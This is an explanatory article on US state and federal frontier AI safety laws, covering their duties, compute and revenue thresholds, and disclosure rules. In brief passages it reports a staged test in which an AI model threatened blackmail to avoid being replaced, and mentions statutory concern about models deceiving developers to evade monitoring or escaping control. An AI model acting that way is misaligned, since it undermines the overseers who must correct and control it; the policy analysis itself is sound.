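# Reporting and Enforcement Burdens in Frontier AI Safety Bills

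## What frontier AI safety bills ask of developers

Frontier AI safety bills are proposed and enacted laws that place duties on the companies building the most powerful general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois each enacted one between September 2025 and July 2026. Congress is considering several proposals but has passed none. The three state laws all require large developers to write a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish it, follow it, and tell the state when something goes badly wrong. Developers that fail to do so face a penalty. Companies, advocates and legislators disagree about how much of this work improves safety and how much is only a burden.

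### The models and the harms

"Frontier model" loosely means one of the most capable AI systems of its day, but a statute needs a more precise definition. California's SB 53, available in full in the AGORA archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025), starts with the "foundation model", which is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning by the developer, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These are usually counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as a multiplication. During training, these steps gradually adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) until its outputs improve. A chip that performed a thousand trillion operations every second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26,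 so developers run many thousands of chips at once.

Legislators use the amount of computation used in training as a proxy for danger because nobody can measure danger directly in advance. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislative staff explained that progress in AI has come mostly from scaling up the resources used in training. The models at the frontier are therefore generally the ones that took the most computation to train. A developer also knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts training, but learns what the model can do only later. The staff conceded that the proxy is imperfect, since a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less computation as training becomes more efficient.

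The bills cover a narrower set of harms than people usually mean by "AI risk." SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of SB 315, has the same definition. These laws don't cover deepfakes, bias or lost jobs unless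 they lead to an incident of that size and kind. They also exclude risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, because the drafters were concerned with the dangers frontier models add to those of a search engine.

The evidence of these harms before California's legislators in 2025 was suggestive at best. The Assembly committee cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students using chatbots took less than an hour to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and obtain protocols for making them. It also cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and the system identified 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours. In a third example, a test of Anthropic's Claude, the model was given information that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair, and it indicated an intent to blackmail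 him. Nobody made a pathogen or a nerve agent, and the blackmail scenario was staged. The committee acknowledged the difficulty of legislating on such evidence. The International AI Safety Report, a survey by nearly 100 experts, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because early measures may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence may allow the damage to happen first.

By July 2026 sponsors spoke with more confidence. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Daniel Didech, who carried the bill in the Illinois House, said at its signing that people had already used AI systems to attack a municipal water and drainage utility. He also alluded to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had called too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. Both examples come from a sponsor and fall well short of the statutory threshold for catastrophe,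 but they concern the world outside the laboratory.

### Five kinds of duty

Most of the burden falls on large frontier developers, meaning those with high revenue. Each must write and publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if so, how it protects the weights from theft, how it responds to incidents, and who inside the company makes sure all this happens. The framework must also cover unreleased models that the company uses internally. None of the three laws sets a level of safety that the framework has to reach, but a company that fails to follow its own published framework violates the law.

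Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. A smaller developer's report contains mainly basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies that already publish a "system card", the technical document that usually accompanies a release, can include the information there.

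Developers must also report critical safety incidents to a state agency. These include actual catastrophes and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks they see in their internal use of models.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, discussed below, pointed out a gap in whistleblower protection. Existing protections mostly cover employees who report illegal conduct, but a company that releases a model in violation of its own safety policy may have broken no law. SB 53 therefore protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Late amendments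 removed contractors, so the bill does not protect outside auditors or the "red-teamers" whom companies hire to attack their models, as the Assembly committee noted. Trade associations argued instead that California's general whistleblower law was already robust and that "substantial danger" is a subjective test in a field where researchers disagree about what is risky.

In each state, the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, and developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But California relies mainly on disclosure, while New York gives rulemaking power to its Department of Financial Services and Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that helped shape the Illinois bill, pointed out that even if an auditor confirms that a company did everything in its framework, the model could still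 be "a risky thing to have out in the world", as Dougherty reported.

### From SB 1047 to the federal bills

These duties remain from a more demanding proposal, California state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to have safety protocols and a full shutdown capability before training a large model. It would also have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required third-party audits and created a state Board of Frontier Models. The legislature passed it in August 2024 despite what Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, described as staunch resistance from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI.

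Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting. Although he objected to the bill's evidence and method, he agreed that there was a problem to solve and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting.

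Newsom then commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, adopted most of these measures. Amendments in its last weeks removed the planned audits, took assessments of internal models out of public view and limited several kinds of reportable incident to cases of actual harm. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, although it still defines what it covers by size. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the provisions dropped since the 2024 bill, including the shutdown requirement and all the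 duties that would have applied before training.

New York followed a similar path in less time. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, with a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she proposed replacing the text with California's, and legislators negotiated some stronger terms back in. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump issued an order against state AI laws, and signed the amendments containing the final version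 on 27 March 2026.

Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The House had passed it unanimously, and only five senators had voted against it. Its sponsors estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, enough to set a national standard in practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports similar bills pending in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

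Congress started later than the states but then moved faster. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have suspended state laws for three years; a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Trahan as a cosponsor. By September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). At the start of December Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious contenders in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by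 Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models, a power no state law includes.

### Who argues for what

The most consistent opposition comes from trade associations. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless amended, and their joint letter, reproduced by the Assembly committee, is the fullest statement of the industry case. They objected that the penalties were out of proportion to paperwork errors, that developers had no period in which to correct a mistake, and that hackers might breach the state agency holding sensitive material. They also complained that the law covers too few companies, because small firms can also build dangerous models. Their larger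 members presumably don't want to carry the heavier duties alone, but the governor's working group had made the same point about small developers.

Leading developers have taken different positions on these bills. Anthropic backed SB 53 and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. OpenAI had resisted SB 1047, but neither it nor Google opposed SB 53, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, though both stressed that federal law should replace the patchwork of state rules. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, including its audits, while the trade association TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. A trade association's view is therefore a poor guide to what the leading developers will accept.

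Few start-ups are anywhere near the thresholds, so venture investors worry more about indirect effects. Brookings reports that some fear the laws will shape what customers and acquirers expect, raising costs even for companies with no legal duty, while others see good governance as a sign that a company is ready to grow. Free-market think tanks are also divided. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns of heavy compliance burdens and exposed trade secrets. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* prefers SB 53 to its "heavy-handed" predecessor, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point.

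The legislators who wrote the bills have the support of a broad coalition. Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, and its supporters included AI safety organisations, the state labour federation and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Many of the bills' backers see the state laws as a minimum. Wisor called the Illinois law "a huge step forward" but also asked for outsiders to judge whether models are ready for release.

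### Burdens and benefits

Frontier AI safety bills can impose direct costs and delay, two quite different burdens that much of the argument fails to separate. Direct costs include staff time, legal advice and fees. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), Illinois also charges each large developer a share of what the state spends on administering its law. Delay could hurt a company racing to release a model far more than the staff time would. The state laws are designed to cause little delay, since developers may publish a transparency report on the day of release and don't need official approval. SB 1047's duties before training could have caused considerable delay, and a licensing system would make delay the main burden.

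Disclosure risk is the chance that a published document or a leaked filing reveals trade secrets or shows attackers where a system is weak. The laws address this by allowing redactions, which the developer must justify, and by exempting filings from public-records requests. The exemptions do not resolve whether a state emergency agency can keep the filings secure. Legal exposure covers penalties and the cost of defending a lawsuit. A company that is liable for breaking its own framework also has a reason to commit to less in it.

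One benefit is deterrence, since a company that must publish its commitments and can be penalized for breaking them has more reason to keep them. Incident reports and whistleblowers also alert officials to a dangerous failure before it recurs where it would do more harm. The same reports supply evidence for later policy. On this point, the working group cited the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. AI developers likewise know more about their models than outsiders do.

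The remaining benefit is a minimum standard for competing developers. It matters most to the dispute because it answers the objection that SB 53 seems pointless if leading developers already do most of what it requires. Supporters often make the same observation to show that the law adds little burden. Anthropic argued in its letter to the legislature that without a mandate, competition could push laboratories to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" as their models grew stronger. On that view, the law is useful because it prevents a retreat and raises the standards of developers whose disclosures fall short, as the legislature found some did. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a prediction about what companies would do without the law, and a company's present good practice cannot confirm it.

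## Choosing which developers are covered

Each duty in these laws applies only to companies above some threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and places more obligations on whoever exceeds it. Some error is unavoidable, because risk rises gradually while a threshold divides companies at a single point.

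The report recommended starting from the purpose of the law. A legislator who wants to protect start-ups might use revenue or headcount, while one who fears misuse might use test results for the relevant capability. Legislators can then narrow the choice by asking how early a company can know its figure, whether experts agree on how to measure it, and whether anyone outside the company can check it.

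### Computing power and training cost

The state laws set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 as its default. Developers can use fairly authoritative methods to estimate their training compute before a run begins, so they know early whether the law will apply to them.

A training compute total does not account for differences in how models are built and used. Models that handle text, images or video need very different amounts of compute. Developers also increasingly spend compute while a model is answering a question, which the training total does not include. Many use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one and can gain abilities that its own training total would not suggest. The working group therefore advised against using compute alone, and thought it might work best as an inexpensive first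 filter for finding companies that deserve a closer look.

Outsiders can check a developer's compute figure only through the businesses that own or run the chips. SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers, as CSIS observes, so each company decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. The working group pointed to an earlier New York law on AI that also let companies judge whether it covered them. Researchers found widespread "null compliance" under that law, in which nobody could tell whether a company was outside its scope or ignoring it.

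*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimated that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $70 million in mid-2024. That is about $2.50 per chip-hour for chips sustaining 10^15 operations a second. If cost rises in proportion to compute, a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. At mid-2024 prices the cost condition was stricter, since a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to meet it. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers companies with less money, while a fixed cost threshold exempts more powerful models. Cost is also harder to measure, because a company that owns its chips will record a different cost for the same training run than one that rents them. The working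 group judged monetary cost difficult to calibrate across developers largely for this reason.

A drafter can also count spending over a longer period than one training run. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, set its threshold at $100 million in total training costs. SB 27, a California bill of December 2026, sets a much higher one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past twelve months, counting compute and staff pay, and have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. The bill would cap the share of compute that these developers can devote to frontier research. A narrow threshold suits it because a mistake about which developers to cover would have serious consequences.

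### Revenue

Revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, much of which costs a small firm as much as a large one. It is also the easiest test to apply because a company already knows its revenue and accountants can check it. SB 53 counts the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year, so a small laboratory inside a conglomerate can't claim to be a small company. A developer that first passes $500 million in 2027 doesn't take on the heavier duties until 2028.

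A revenue test can miss a laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors but little to sell. The working group was wary of company-level measures because some leading AI developers are small by conventional measures such as headcount, while a large, established company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. SB 53 mostly avoids covering the second kind of company because it applies its revenue test only to companies already above the compute threshold, so a supermarket chain with a chatbot, for example, has no duties under it.

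A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, tries to cover well-funded laboratories with low sales. Its tests include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than 500 employees working on AI, and $500 million in revenue from AI products. It also requires the company to have AI of frontier capability. A longer list of tests makes it harder for developers to avoid coverage, but it also creates more room for dispute. The valuation test, for example, counts only companies where AI makes up a "substantial portion" of value or operations.

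### Capability

A capability test comes closest to what legislators care about. For example, a law could cover any model that scores above a given level at finding software vulnerabilities, regardless of its size or its owner's revenue. Outsiders with access to the model could repeat the test, which makes the result easier to verify than a compute total.

A capability test can't trigger duties that apply before or during training, because a developer learns the result only after building the model. Experts also disagree about which evaluations are trustworthy. And a company that owes duties only if its model proves dangerous has a reason not to test it thoroughly.

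SB 53 selects companies by size and leaves each large developer to set capability thresholds in its own safety framework. This is close to the filter the working group had in mind, except that the heavier duties also depend on revenue, which doesn't measure whether a model is dangerous.

The European Union gives its regulator more discretion. Models above 10^25 FLOP count as posing systemic risk by default, but the regulator may also consider dataset size, benchmark results, energy use and reach, including whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can issue alerts about models that fall below every numerical threshold. A company under 10^25 FLOP therefore can't be sure that it will avoid the heavier rules.

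### The two tiers of SB 53

Under SB 53, anyone who trains or begins to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer. All frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, and they may not retaliate against whistleblowers or make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

Developers with revenue above $500 million must also have a safety framework that they review every year, public and confidential risk summaries, and an anonymous channel for employees. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* explains that the civil penalty for breaking the disclosure rules applies only to these large developers. A small developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but doesn't face that fine.

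Legislators added the lighter tier late, in the September 2025 amendments. In July they had added a revenue condition of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups, and companies below it had no duties under the transparency rules. The amendments raised the figure to $500 million and extended the basic duties to every developer above the compute line. Companies earning between $100 million and $500 million therefore no longer needed a framework, while start-ups above the compute line took on new duties.

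Few companies were close to either tier. In the summer of 2025, only OpenAI and xAI had both publicly known models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and revenue above the $100 million threshold then proposed. Public information probably understated the number, because Anthropic, which was not one of the two, wrote to the legislature that September as a company expecting the law to govern its systems. Training runs have grown since, so the number is almost certainly higher now. New York will provide an official count, because large developers must register with its Department of Financial Services, which must publish their names.

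Three hypothetical companies illustrate how much the choice of test matters. A laboratory with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A start-up with $50 million in revenue has used its investors' money to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. An established software company with $10 billion in revenue has trained a model using 4 × 10^25 FLOP. At the mid-2024 price of compute, these training runs would cost about $210 million, $84 million and $28 million, respectively.

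| Test | $2 billion laboratory | $50 million start-up | $10 billion company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost | In | Out | Out |
| SB 53 in July 2025: above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in revenue | In | Out | Out |
| SB 53 as enacted | Heavier tier | Lighter tier | Out |
| EU default: above 10^25 FLOP | In | In | In |

The laboratory is covered under every test, and the argument is about the other two companies. Both companies' status under SB 53 could change. If the $10 billion company bought the start-up, the start-up would move to the heavier tier, because the law counts affiliates' revenue. The $10 billion company could also cross the compute threshold without building a new model, because later modifications count towards a model's total. If it kept refining its current model for long enough, it would become a large frontier developer.

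### Whether size is the wrong test

SB 53 would impose no requirements on the $10 billion company even if its model were the best of the three at breaking into computer networks. Governor Newsom raised this danger from smaller models in his veto of SB 1047. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards "to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet used this point to argue against SB 53. In a joint letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, they wrote that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models rivalled those of much larger American developers, and the working group's statement that company-level thresholds "may inadvertently ignore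 key players". They quoted the working group fairly, but they described the amended bill as if it placed no requirements on small developers above the compute threshold, when it had just placed those developers in the tier with lighter requirements.

DeepSeek is also a poor example for those who wanted the revenue condition removed. Its technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, lists 37 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers used for each piece of text) and 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, of training data. By the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of Europe's. Removing the revenue condition would therefore have put the full set of duties on the invented start-up but not on DeepSeek. DeepSeek's case shows the weakness of the compute threshold,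 and the remedies for that are a much lower threshold or a capability test.

In a letter to the legislature, Anthropic defended the exemption, praising SB 53 for focusing on large companies and sparing smaller ones that "are less likely to develop powerful models" and should not carry unnecessary burdens. The first reason doesn't apply to the companies in dispute, because a start-up above 10^26 FLOP has already built a powerful model by the law's own measure. Its low revenue is no sign that the model is safe. Exempting it can be justified only by the burden it would otherwise face and the hope that few companies will stay small for long after training at that scale.

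Start-up investors worry that compute thresholds will come to cover smaller companies. In October 2026 the venture investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, because it would treat any model above 10^25 FLOP as a frontier model. He predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A training run of that size costs around $7 million at 2024 prices, and will cost less as chips improve, so his concern is reasonable if compute is the only test. A second condition can address it, as in SB 27, which uses the same 10^25 figure but would leave out nearly every start-up because it covers only developers that also spend $1 billion on research.

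The trade associations' size argument would widen the burden, while the other requests in their letter would lighten it. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation, enforcement limited to material failures, a more flexible deadline for incident reports, less frequent summaries of internal risks and no duty to justify redactions. The requests are consistent with the argument if the associations wanted a broad law with mild duties, and they did end the letter by calling for a "risk-based framework for all frontier models". Such a framework needs to specify which capabilities bring a company under the law, but the letter, as the committee reproduced it, did not name any. Without them, the size argument worked better as a reason to hold SB 53 back than as a plan for redrawing it.

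How much a coverage error matters depends on the duties a bill imposes. Covering a harmless model by mistake could have delayed its developer by months under SB 1047, while under SB 53 the developer only has to produce some documents. This largely explains why Newsom could reject one bill with a 10^26 threshold and sign another a year later. Missing a dangerous small model is equally serious under both, and Newsom's administration has since moved to address it. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends state-set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, this would cover far more companies than the trade associations proposed.

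### Modified models, open weights and universities

Most businesses that use frontier AI adapt a model that somebody else trained. SB 53 appears not to cover them if their adjustments are small. In the committee's summary, a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. On that reading, a hospital that fine-tunes a very large model for its own use would be covered only if it supplied the 10^26 FLOP itself, even though fine-tuning counts towards the total.

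The trade associations noted that downstream developers can change a model in ways that increase its risk. They wanted the bill to state that the original developer's obligations end once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified the model. This is fair to the original developer, which may not know what others have done. Combined with the compute threshold, though, it would often leave nobody responsible for the modified version. The working group suggested giving the original developer and the downstream modifier different obligations, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does.

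The problem is worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. SB 53 does not exempt them. It defines deployment to include making a model available for modification or copying, so publishing the weights triggers a transparency report, just as opening a paid service does. The duty to report an incident begins when the developer discovers it, which protects a company that can't see what others do with its model. A threshold based on the number of users would work badly for open models because their developers often can't count them.

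New York exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they engage in academic research, while California has no such exemption. The difference will affect few universities while a qualifying training run costs tens of millions of dollars. But if a major private research university did train a model at that scale in California, the revenue test would probably put it in the heavier tier with OpenAI, because such universities take in far more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants, hospitals and gifts. The $50 million start-up would stay in the lighter tier.

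### Moving the line

Any fixed compute threshold will go out of date. The Assembly committee cited a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times the training compute of 2023, and that the multiple would reach 10,000 by 2030, which implies growth of roughly three to five times a year. A threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP will therefore cover more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, while efficiency improvements will let developers build dangerous models below it. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the models behind the frontier but also miss more of the dangerous ones, which is why the working group wanted legislators to be able to replace the measure itself.

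California's legislature must pass a bill to change which developers are covered. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department has to consult academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies, and it may propose criteria based on capability. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, by which time, on the committee's figures, the largest training runs would have grown at least threefold.

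Earlier versions of the law would have allowed its scope to be updated faster. SB 1047 would have let a new state board update the scope by regulation, and SB 53 originally gave that power to the attorney general. The attorney general could not have extended the law to developers with fewer resources or to those well behind the frontier without new legislation. Legislators removed the attorney general's power in September 2025, along with other changes meant to satisfy opponents. This made the law's scope more predictable for companies and gave them a chance to lobby against every expansion.

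Gluck contrasts California's reliance on recommendations with the New York regulator's power to make rules directly. An agency normally can't change a number in a statute unless legislators have permitted it, so this power may be most useful for questions the number leaves open, such as how to count distillation or synthetic data towards 10^26 FLOP. The answers could decide whether a particular company is covered, and the regulator can provide them without waiting for a new law.

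Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that analysed SB 53, introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026, before the department had made its first recommendations. The bill would rewrite SB 53 and lower its compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. If the $500 million revenue condition stays, the start-up in the example would remain in the lighter tier, and the $10 billion company would go from no duties to all of them.

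## Choosing what developers must publish

California requires large frontier developers to maintain a safety framework, write a transparency report for every release, and regularly summarize the risks from using their own models internally. The framework and reports are public, but the summaries go only to the state. None of these documents has to meet a set standard of safety, so drafters are choosing how much a company must reveal, how often, and to whom.

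### The safety framework

SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
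4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing the company internally so that all of this happens;
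10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The word "approaches" gives companies a lot of discretion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that developers need only say "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. A company that never hires outside evaluators could apparently satisfy the requirement about third parties by writing that it uses none.

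A developer must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material modification, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The statute's wording would let a company loosen a commitment, release a model under the looser version and explain the change a few weeks later. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise these documents, points out that the statute also doesn't define "material modification".

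New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same ten topics, yearly review and 30-day period. But the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, which gives the state a stronger basis for objecting to a vague paragraph. New York's regulator can also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), so the required contents may grow without a new statute.

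Illinois also copied California's topics, but *Public Act 104-0538* delays the duty to publish a framework until 1 January 2028. By then, companies will have had two years' experience complying with California's law and one year's with New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized", which is fair for their publication requirements. Illinois's main addition is that developers must also publish some information about the results of their yearly audits.

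### The report at release

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Giving outside testers access to the model doesn't count as deployment. Besides the basic product information described earlier, the report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the kinds of output the model supports. Most companies would put nearly all of this on a product page anyway.

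The risk summaries that large developers must add also include the results of the assessments and any other steps the company took to follow its framework. They are the only part of the report that covers the model's dangers. The $50 million start-up in the earlier comparison, which has trained a model above the compute threshold, would therefore have to publish which languages its model supports but not whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent.

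Several provisions reduce the burden on developers, besides the rule that a system card can serve as the report. Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without revealing what they are protecting, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The ban on false or misleading statements exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a company that tests a model honestly but reports a wrong conclusion should not be in violation.

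### Risk inside the company

Developers often use a model internally before they sell it, and a report published at release comes too late to reveal what happened in the meantime. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* raises the concern that sufficiently capable systems might learn to deceive their developers and evade oversight, which could happen as easily during internal use as after release. The Assembly committee agreed that the most serious risks "may emerge well before deployment".

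The September 2025 amendments replaced the planned publication of internal-use risk assessments with a confidential summary. Developers send this summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose and communicate in writing. The same amendments added the good-faith exception. In their letter on the bill, the trade associations also welcomed amendments that had reduced the detail required in frameworks.

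In New York a developer may request a different schedule, but the state office has to agree. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's list of reports that officials may share covers critical incidents and whistleblowers' disclosures but does not mention these summaries. In Illinois the summaries go to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

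The California and New York texts both require a summary of "any assessment" of internal-use risk, so a developer that hasn't made an assessment has nothing to send. The framework partly closes this gap, because it must describe how the developer assesses internal risk and the developer must then follow that description, but a vague description would leave the gap open.

### The case for publication

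The working group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. Because frontier companies hold much of the expertise, the law lets them design their own risk management, but they must disclose what they do and the evidence for it so that the government can check their claims. The approach also responds to the evidence dilemma, because disclosure supplies evidence for the next law while committing the state to very little.

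The working group's tobacco analogy supports disclosing assessment results better than it supports disclosing safety frameworks. The tobacco companies hid research findings. A safety framework is mostly a plan, and a rule requiring cigarette makers to publish their safety procedures might have revealed nothing about cancer. The nearest equivalents to the hidden research are the assessment results in a large developer's transparency report and the summaries of internal-use risk. SB 53 requires only a summary of the results in the public report, and it keeps the internal-use summaries confidential. Someone who finds the analogy persuasive should want more disclosure of results than the law requires, and should care less about the ten topics a framework must cover.

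Publication also helps people outside government, including researchers, who can compare companies. The working group noted that businesses building on a model can choose better safeguards if they know what the original developer found and did. The Assembly committee was concerned that system cards vary so much in depth that some models may look safer because their developers wrote about them differently. A common list of contents should reduce that problem slightly.

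### What the law adds to existing practice

In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalize practices that it and other leading laboratories already followed, and that it would have an important effect on safety. Both claims can be true only if the law changes what other companies do now or what all of the companies would otherwise do later.

There is decent evidence that other companies' disclosures fell short. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that six companies that had promised a framework at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published one. Some of the six may be too small for California's law to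 affect them. xAI is a more telling case. Its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, which would now be illegal for a large developer.

Anthropic's prediction that competition would erode disclosure is an argument for a legal minimum, so that no company can gain an advantage by disclosing less than its rivals. SB 53 sets such a minimum for disclosure but a much weaker one for safety, because a company may weaken its commitments as long as it publishes the new version and gives a reason.

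In February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Anthropic had itself warned legislators about such retreats. It explained the change at length, and Stelling and colleagues cite this as a model of how to revise a framework openly. A transparency law should produce that kind of openness, but SB 53 did nothing to prevent the retreat.

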